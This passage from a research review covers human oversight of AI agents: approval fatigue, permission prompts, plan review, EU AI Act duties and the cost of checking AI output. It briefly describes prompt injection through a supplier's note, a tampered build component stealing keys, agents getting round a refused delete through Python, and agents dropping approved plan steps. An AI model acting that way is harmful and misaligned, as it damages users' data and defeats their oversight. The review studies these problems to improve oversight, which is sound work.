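| Plan | The intended approach and scope | Unstated assumptions, and whether the agent will follow the plan | One or a few per task |
| Each action | The exact next step | How the steps combine, and often what a command really does | Up to dozens per task |
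| Finished work | What the agent produced or changed | How it got there, and harm outside the result | One per task |

A wrong approach is easiest to correct in the plan, before anyone has built on it. But people do not always read plans closely. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use AI coding agents at work or in training. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or moved straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which is reasonable if the approach is sound. Another skipped a section that would have saved them half an hour during deployment.

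Even a careful reader can't tell from a plan whether its premises are true. One plan described in Felder and colleagues' interviews relied on a connection that a network restriction made impossible, and the only record of the restriction was deep in another team's documentation. Agents also depart from plans. One interviewee had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out.

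Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve each action in April 2026. They note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file the agent edits and each command it runs. The prompt shows the exact command, but the user may not be able to tell from it what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of an ordinary command to build a program. If an attacker has tampered with a component that the program uses, the same command can read the user's private login key and change their system settings, and the prompt would look no different.

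Refusing an action may not prevent its effect either. Zhong and colleagues found in public reports that an agent that cannot delete a file with the usual command can delete it with a line of Python. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

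Finished work shows what the agent actually did, but the approver can reject it without loss only if the agent worked on a copy or someone can reverse the changes. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved data or secrets that nobody could recover. That figure probably exaggerates how often harm is permanent, because people are more likely to report serious losses than minor ones.

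The file system YoloFS keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent the effects of each command. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. YoloFS still asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files, because a leaked password can't be taken back.

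An agent can also pause for confirmation at chosen points during a task. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred this to confirming everything at the end. This preference isn't evidence that they caught more errors, but a pause before the first irreversible step would at least give people a chance to catch errors before taking it.

### Anthropic's data on approval fatigue

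Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains by far the largest experiment on it discussed here. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user to approve commands one at a time. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

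Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The remaining figures follow from Anthropic's counts of the cases where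 the two disagreed:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, or about 5%. Adding a person who reviewed commands as the testers did after the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

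Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even at the start. Showing people fewer prompts might prevent the decline without making them good at judging commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

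Developers might be more careful with their own code than the testers, who were working on an artificial project, had no files of their own to lose, and may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Anthropic also sells the product, benefits if people let it run for longer, and chose the commands and the comparison. The result should still be taken seriously because it comes from more than a thousand people. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary by a software developer, accepts that the automated check is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

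The experiment has no false-alarm rate for the testers or the automated check, so the catch rates cannot show that the check has a higher d′. The check almost certainly doesn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything, because nobody could work with it if it did. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action, but that figure does not show how many blocked actions were harmless.

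The rejection rates of 39% for plans and 3% for permission requests do not measure accuracy either. If 3% of permission requests were bad and users rejected exactly those, every decision would be correct. Users may reject a plan because it is wrong or because they have thought of something to add. The rate for plans also varies between systems, and Felder and colleagues cite another coding agent whose users approved 82% of its plans. Still, the gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people treat the two kinds of request differently, probably because a plan is written for them to read and a command is not.

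Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not random samples, an AI model graded them, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who use auto mode. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The automated check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

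Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment is a reason to keep those reviews separate from other prompts. People are more likely to pay attention to a request they receive once a week than to the sixtieth prompt of an afternoon.

### Requests that explain the consequences

Some researchers have tried to make approval more informed instead of replacing it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) considers harm that no single action reveals. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is right and the file name looks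 ordinary.

The design repeats the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and adds a sentence about the combined effect, saying that the agent is about to send an attachment that contains raw invoice rows. Links lead to the events that support this sentence. The display doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge it.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

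| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

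People rejected more legitimate requests as the displays improved, but unsafe approvals fell by much more, and d′ rose from about 1.3 in the first row to 1.8 in the last. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Organising it reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the new display.

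Outside an experiment, software has to work out an action's consequence before it can display it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. It reported six others as unknown because it lacked the evidence to judge them, and it missed seven, so a user would get no warning about those. Nobody has tested how people respond when the summary is wrong. The study also made violations far more common than they would be in ordinary use. And 33 seconds is a long time to spend on a request that appears dozens of times a day. This kind of display seems best suited to a few consequential actions, such as sending files outside the company.

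### Plans that are easier to challenge

After their interviews, Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a system meant to make plan approval more thorough. The agent has to list its assumptions with the evidence for each, explain its main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and state how it will test the result. The developer can comment on or edit any part of the plan, and the agent then revises it.

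Sixteen developers each planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, including the agent's revision time, and 8.2 minutes without it. Developers asked for tests or evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times without it, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with it and 7 times without.

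They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4), but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. With 16 people and three questions per plan, the quiz could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result suggests that a more detailed approval process can increase confidence without increasing understanding, as the redesigned display for Magentic-UI seems to have done.

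The clearest benefit appeared after approval. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans and checked whether they followed the changes that developers had requested. The agents followed 31 of 33 changes in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Six of the seven they ignored in the ordinary plans were about testing, final checks or working in small steps. Every finished program passed the researchers' tests for the requested feature, including one in which the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. A reviewer who approved only the finished work, based on those tests, would have missed the omission.

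Waypoint also gave the agents extra instructions while they wrote the code, so the better follow-through may not come from the review. Because the researchers did not plant errors in the plans, the study cannot show whether developers caught more of them. Spending ten extra minutes seems reasonable for a large or risky feature, and most participants preferred Waypoint for those. For a small bug fix, it would probably take more time than it saved.

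### Rules that users write in advance

People could also avoid repeated approval requests by deciding once what the AI may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

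One group approved every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model refers some | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
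| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than people asked to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points after adjustment. Their difference from the AI-referral group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules themselves did little harm, because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. Participants approved by hand 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

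It is unclear why they approved so many. Choosing "never" removed some actions before anyone saw a prompt, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more permissive about that category. This cannot fully explain the result, because the group also blocked fewer actions in total. Having written rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Late in the study, Yan added participants to the rules group only, which makes the groups less comparable than in a fully randomised experiment.

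Approving an unrequested action was not necessarily a mistake, because users have the authority to extend a task. At least 84% of people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which they had not requested but might have welcomed. The results therefore do not measure how often people catch mistakes, as tests with planted errors do. They do show that referring the right actions to a person is not enough to prevent unrequested ones. The AI model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the user every time, and users approved nearly half of them. A rule prevents such actions only if people are willing to choose "never". Of the 35 rule-writers, 10 chose it for private information, but few did for anything else.

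### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used to select job applicants, judge people's creditworthiness or decide who gets a place in education. Most coding agents and email assistants fall outside this category unless someone uses them for such a purpose.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

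- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

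Together, the two articles require more than formal authority. An employer would probably not comply if it gave a recruiter the right to reject an AI-generated shortlist but no way to understand how the system produced it. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum time per decision, and neither generally requires a person to approve each output. A recruiter could formally meet every condition and still accept nearly every shortlist without reading it.

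The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by recognising faces on camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The 2027 date covers uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit. The 2028 date covers AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

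## When review costs more than it saves

A person who checks an AI system's work could have spent that time doing the work. Review is worthwhile only if it saves time or money or produces a better result than the person would have produced alone. Under some ordinary conditions, it does none of these.

### A simple cost comparison

In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi turn this into a calculation. A worker can do a task by hand and get it right with probability p_w. Alternatively, the worker can give it to an AI system that gets it right with probability p_a, and then check the output. If the worker finds an error, they discard the output and do the task from scratch. With φ as the catch rate, the chance of success is:

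success = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

The first term covers the cases where the AI is right. The second covers those where the AI is wrong, the worker notices, and the worker then gets it right. Running the AI usually costs so little that we can ignore it, so the worker's expected cost is:

cost = cost of checking + (1 − p_a) × φ × cost of doing the task

In the main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. To get back to 75%, the worker has to catch about 38% of the AI's errors. The physicians who missed two thirds of faulty message drafts would fall just short, since they caught only one third. A worker who catches half the errors reaches 78%, which is better than either could do alone. A worker who catches every error would still reach only 91%, because they get a quarter of the redone tasks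 wrong.

At a 50% catch rate, the worker redoes 17.5% of the tasks, so checking saves effort only if it takes less than about 82% as much work as doing the task. That is easy to achieve for a formatted report, but much harder for a diagnosis that the doctor can check only by examining the patient. If a check takes as much work as the task, the worker puts in 117.5% of the original effort to raise the success rate by three percentage points, which may still be worthwhile when errors are dangerous.

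Workers often repair a faulty draft instead of starting again. If a repair takes a third as long as the whole task, checking drafts saves time as long as it takes less than 94% of the time needed for the whole task, compared with 82% if workers start again.

### The effect of false alarms

These formulas have no term for false alarms. In practice, reviewers also reject correct outputs, redo work that was already right, and sometimes get it wrong. If f is the false-alarm rate, the success rate falls by p_a × f × (1 − p_w), and the worker redoes a further p_a × f of the tasks. With the same 75% and 65%, the results are:

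| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Success rate | Tasks redone | Checking saves effort if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 50% | 0% | 78.1% | 17.5% | 82.5% of the task |
| Some false alarms | 50% | 10% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| More false alarms | 50% | 20% | 74.9% | 30.5% | 69.5% |
| As the EduPanel experts behaved | 44% | 10% | 74.9% | 21.9% | 78.1% |
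| The same experts with a much lower criterion | 90% | 56% | 79.5% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

Catching half the errors brings no benefit if the false-alarm rate is 20%. Reviewers who behaved like the experts who checked scores of teaching videos would do almost exactly as well without the AI. They could reach 79.5% by rejecting much more readily, but they would then redo two tasks in three.

False alarms matter more as AI improves, because there are more correct outputs to reject. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the worker still 75%. A reviewer who catches half the errors and rejects 10% of the correct outputs would redo 12% of the tasks and lower the success rate from 95% to 94.5%. This assumes that the reviewer's new answer always replaces the AI's. A sensible reviewer who gets a different answer would compare the two, which protects accuracy but takes longer.

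### Small differences in checking ability

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi assume that workers choose how they work, know how accurate the AI is, and weigh their own effort against their own stake in the outcome. The paper's main result is that such a worker does best by delegating either every task of a given kind or none, so a tiny difference in checking ability can switch a worker from one to the other.

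In the example, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution. The institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself. The most thorough possible check takes one unit of the worker's effort, while a lighter check takes less effort and catches less.

Suppose a task takes one unit of work to do by hand, and two workers differ only in how well they check the AI's output. At full effort, one would catch 41.2% of the AI's errors and the other 41.9%. The formulas imply that the first worker should do the task by hand, with a 75% success rate. The second should delegate it and check at about three quarters of full effort, which catches 35% of the errors and gives a 74.3% success rate. Delegating and checking take the second worker 0.88 units of work instead of 1. That saving is worth slightly more to the worker than the lost accuracy,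 but the institution is worse off, which makes the better checker the less valuable employee.

The harm is small in that case, but it grows when the task takes more effort. If the task takes two units of effort by hand, a worker who could catch no more than about 25% of errors does best to delegate it without checking. The worker saves two units and loses 1.4, a tenth of their stake. The institution loses 2.6 units through the extra failures and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort.

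A more accurate AI can lower the success rate if it is still less accurate than the worker. On the one-unit task, when the AI is right 65% of the time, a weak checker works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the institution buys a system that is right 68% of the time, the same worker does best by delegating without checking, and the success rate falls to 68%.

This can happen without laziness or automation bias, though workers who overestimate the AI will delegate even more. Training people to resist automation bias would therefore not solve the problem. An institution could give workers a larger stake in the result, or reward checking if it can observe how carefully people check. On the two-unit task, unchecked delegation stops being better than manual work once the worker's stake rises above 20 units.

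Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also apply the formulas to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 possible findings. The clinician alone got 17 cases right, the AI alone 14, and the clinician with the AI 15. Using the AI cut the clinician's average time per case by about a third, from 172.5 to 116.8 seconds. According to the formulas, the clinician spent 106.7 seconds on each check and caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. To match their unaided accuracy, they would have had to catch about 28%.

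The 9.3% comes from a single extra correct case. It also assumes no false alarms, but the total would be the same if the clinician had fixed four of the AI's errors and made three of its correct readings wrong. The example shows how to apply the formulas to real records, but it is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

### Drafted replies to patients

AI-drafted replies to patient messages are a good test of whether review takes more time than it saves, because the health record logs how long clinicians spend on each step. In the San Diego trial, 52 physicians received drafts, some earlier than others, and another 70 were a comparison group. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, saved no time replying, and sent longer replies.

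*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports similar difficulties at a large health system in New York. The researchers analysed the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts they were shown, and better instructions to the AI raised usage from 12% to 20% over the period. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the median response time as 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. Staff chose when to use a draft and may have done so mainly for easy messages, so the AI may not have caused even this 24-second saving.

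Saving 24 seconds on about a fifth of the messages that came with a draft averages less than five seconds per message across all of them. If staff spent just six seconds reading each draft they didn't use, they would lose the whole gain. They probably need longer than that to read one properly. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. If the message takes 20 seconds to read, the draft adds another 27. The software also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. The logs do not record whether staff read the drafts they didn't use. If staff learned to ignore them, they would have lost much less time.

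AI drafts can fail to save time even when clinicians use them often. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital working in a language other than English, where clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time. Those who kept a reasonable amount of the text wrote their replies faster, but longer reading times cancelled the gain.

Time savings may not capture everything that matters to clinicians. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a pilot with 162 clinicians in which reading and writing times did not change, but workload and exhaustion scores fell significantly. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page. But people can also easily believe that AI saves them time when it doesn't. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, healthcare professionals who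 used generative AI for documentation estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of comparable non-users.

### What clinicians change in a draft

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They trained a model to match the two texts sentence by sentence and count what the clinician would have to add or delete. Drafts from the best systems would require 25% to 26% less editing than writing the reply from scratch.

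Most of the clinician's remaining work would be deleting text. Drafts from the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20% of their text matched the clinician's reply. The score treats additions and deletions as equal work. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, so the score may understate how much work the drafts save, but the clinician still has to read each sentence before deciding whether to delete it.

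Seegmiller and colleagues also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have reduced editing by only 24%, so the best AI drafts were about as close to what a clinician wanted as a colleague's reply would be. Much of the editing probably reflects personal preference. When the work that review adds is compared with the work it saves, this editing resembles a false alarm, because the clinician rewrites something that was already acceptable. A more accurate model would not remove this extra work, but a model adapted to the individual clinician might.

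Other edits clearly matter. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special adaptation did so in 2% of their drafts. These models proposed treatment or tests in 82% of their drafts, compared with 19% of the clinicians' replies. A doctor who has to think of the missing question has already done the hardest part of writing the reply.

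According to the Dartmouth article, physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. That is plausible, but the team did not time anyone in this study and plans to do so in future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. At 75%, Burdick thinks editing may take longer than starting again. A 26% cut leaves about 74% of the editing, uncomfortably close to that figure. Burdick also reports that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, so providing drafts only for those might already be worthwhile.

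### Delegating a step or a whole task

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the screens of 48 people hired to do 16 tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing logos. They could use any software, and about a quarter used AI. People who handed one step to AI, such as finding design ideas ("augmentation"), worked 24.3% faster than people who used no AI, while those who handed over the whole task ("automation") worked 17.7% slower.

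People who handed one step to AI kept much the same workflow as those without AI. People who handed over everything moved from building to reviewing and debugging, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to this extra work. They also suggest that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over the whole task. These people would have been slower anyway, and would also have needed longer to check the result. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi worry about roughly this kind of worker, except that a rational worker would have expected the checking to take so long.

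The comparison includes only about three cases of automation, because about 12 of the 48 people used AI and three quarters of those used it for single steps. Workers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the tools are now more than a year old. The 17.7% figure is therefore best treated as an illustration of how review can use up the time that delegation saves.

Giving a person the right step can help a lot. In one data analysis task, an AI agent failed because it could not find its way through the folders. When a person first located the files, which was quick, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

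### Reviewing and redoing long tasks

Reviewing a draft reply takes seconds, but reviewing a financial model can take hours. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated this cost for a benchmark of realistic professional tasks from 44 occupations. The team, at OpenAI, calculated the time an expert would need if they let the AI try once, reviewed the result, and did the whole task themselves if it was not good enough:

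expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the AI's win rate, the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred its output to a human expert's. On 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review it.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody reviews | Speed-up with review, one attempt | Speed-up with review, repeated attempts |
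|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, which made it 90 times as fast as the expert, but counting the time spent reviewing and redoing its work cuts the speed-up to 12%. With GPT-4o, the expert would have finished sooner without AI. Since a review takes 27% as long as doing the task, trying the AI saves time only if its win rate is above roughly 28%.

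These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would do better. With the same review time, a model that won 80% of the time would roughly double the expert's speed. A model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each result. Beyond a certain point, speeding up review therefore raises productivity more than improving the model does.

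The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. It assumes the expert redoes everything that did not win, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the human version. The review times also come from graders comparing several pieces of work, which may take longer than judging one. But the calculation is very optimistic in assuming that the reviewer always knows whether the AI's work is good enough, which in the earlier formulas means a catch rate of 100% and no false alarms. A reviewer at work would not have a human expert's version to compare with the AI's, as the graders did. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, a category that covered about 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's failures.

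*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, reused the same 220 tasks. It reports that experts who used AI took about 23% less time than those who did not, including time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. For GPT-5, the earlier formula gives a saving of 11% with one attempt and 28% with repeated attempts, and the new figure falls between the two. So the earlier estimate of a modest saving seems about right for experts who do the checking themselves.

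Zeinali and colleagues also calculate that GLM 5.2, an AI model, saves an average of 1.64 expert hours (98 minutes) per task when it works alone. They count time as saved only when an AI judge found the model's work at least as good as the expert's, but they don't include the time a person would need to identify those results. If an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, as in GDPval, the review would take longer than the time saved. The comparison is rough because the two averages weight the tasks differently, but it shows how misleading an estimate of savings can be when it leaves out review.

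### More output than people can check

The calculations so far treat each task separately and assume that a reviewer is available. When AI makes drafts cheap, people also produce more of them, while the number of qualified reviewers stays the same for years. Gan gives an equation for the share of outputs that can then receive a check:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)

G is the number of outputs, m is the share of them that a machine can check, V is the reviewers' total capacity, and κ is the capacity that one output requires. The result cannot exceed 100%, so the equation applies only when there is more work than the reviewers can handle.

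In Gan's example, machines can check 20% of the outputs, and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% receive a check. If the volume doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share checked falls to 40%. A team that starts with 100 outputs goes from 40 unchecked outputs to 120. To keep checking 60%, the team would have to double its reviewing capacity, halve the time each check takes, or raise the share that machines can check from 20% to about 47%. If machines can check everything, as with machine-checked proofs, the extra volume does no harm.

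The equation doesn't show how many of the unchecked outputs are wrong, or which outputs people should check first. A team that checks the riskiest 40% may be better protected than one that checks 60% at random. κ is also fixed in the equation, but an overloaded reviewer can spend less time on each output. Every draft then still gets a review, but the reviewer is likely to catch a smaller share of the errors.

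Gan's data on ICLR, a machine learning conference, fit that pattern. Submissions have grown rapidly, yet each paper has still received about four reviews since 2021. Reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers less confident in their judgements. Other changes in who reviews for the conference could also explain this, but counting only the reviews per paper would not reveal it.

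## Choosing what people review and how to help them

When reviewers have time for only some of an AI system's outputs, an organisation has to decide which ones to send them. Routing means sending some outputs to a person and releasing the rest without review. Most research on routing uses the AI's own confidence to guess which outputs are wrong.

### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the 1,918 AI-written sentences that their online workers had checked for factual accuracy. They built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

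The AI was right 87.7% of the time. The majority vote of the people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better than the AI. The reported percentages imply these approximate numbers of correct verdicts:

| | 280 least confident | Other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 169 (60.5%) | 1,513 (92%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
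| People alone | 200 (71.3%) | 1,346 (82%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |
| People for the 280, AI for the rest | 200 | 1,513 | 1,713 (89.3%) |

Routing added 31 correct verdicts. Each of the 280 sentences had five or six human ratings, and each person rated about 25 sentences an hour. The ratings therefore took about 60 hours of work, or roughly two hours for each extra correct verdict.

The method requires the AI's confidence to be calibrated, so that about 60% of the verdicts it gives with 60% confidence are right. It also requires people's errors to differ from the AI's, because sending people the sentences the AI struggles with achieves nothing if they struggle with the same ones. The AI's accuracy was 32 points lower on the sentences it was unconfident about than on those it was confident about, while people's accuracy was only 11 points lower.

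Calibration without the second condition can make matters worse. Suppose a person is always 75% confident and right 75% of the time. An AI is 90% confident on half the cases and 60% confident on the other half, and its accuracy matches both figures, so it is also right 75% of the time overall. The person is right on every case in the first half and on 50% of those in the second. If whichever is more confident decides each case, the AI decides the first half and is right 90% of the time, while the person decides the second half and is right 50% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 70%, lower than either would achieve alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that the problem is general. Averaging the two predictions, taking a majority vote and deferring to the more confident party can all do worse than the less accurate party alone.

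An organisation therefore has to measure how well its own reviewers do on the cases it plans to send them. It should also choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another. Jain and colleagues chose and tested their cut-off on the same sentences, so their gain of 1.6 points is probably a little too high, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

Routing also makes faults more common in the work that reviewers see. About 40% of the AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences were wrong, compared with 12% overall. Reviewers can therefore reject more readily than they could if faults were rare.

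### What to show the reviewer

The fact-checker had already gathered evidence on the 280 sentences, and Jain and colleagues wanted to know how much of it to show people. They gave nine groups different parts of the AI's work and compared them with a tenth group that had no help. The groups averaged about 72 people. Five of the displays show the pattern:

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
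|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% and 64.0%) |
| Verdict and confidence score | Rose | Fell |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The quotations were the only aid that helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much, despite seeing a warning that they could be mistaken. The AI was wrong on two in five of these sentences, so the harm from relying on it too much cancelled out the benefit.

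Quotations may work because they shorten the search and leave the judgement to the person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. A quotation from a named website meets that condition, unlike many long chains of AI reasoning. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI system, some of whom saw its work step by step. They put effort into the intermediate steps and did not follow the AI blindly, but they averaged 66%, below the 70% the AI scored alone.

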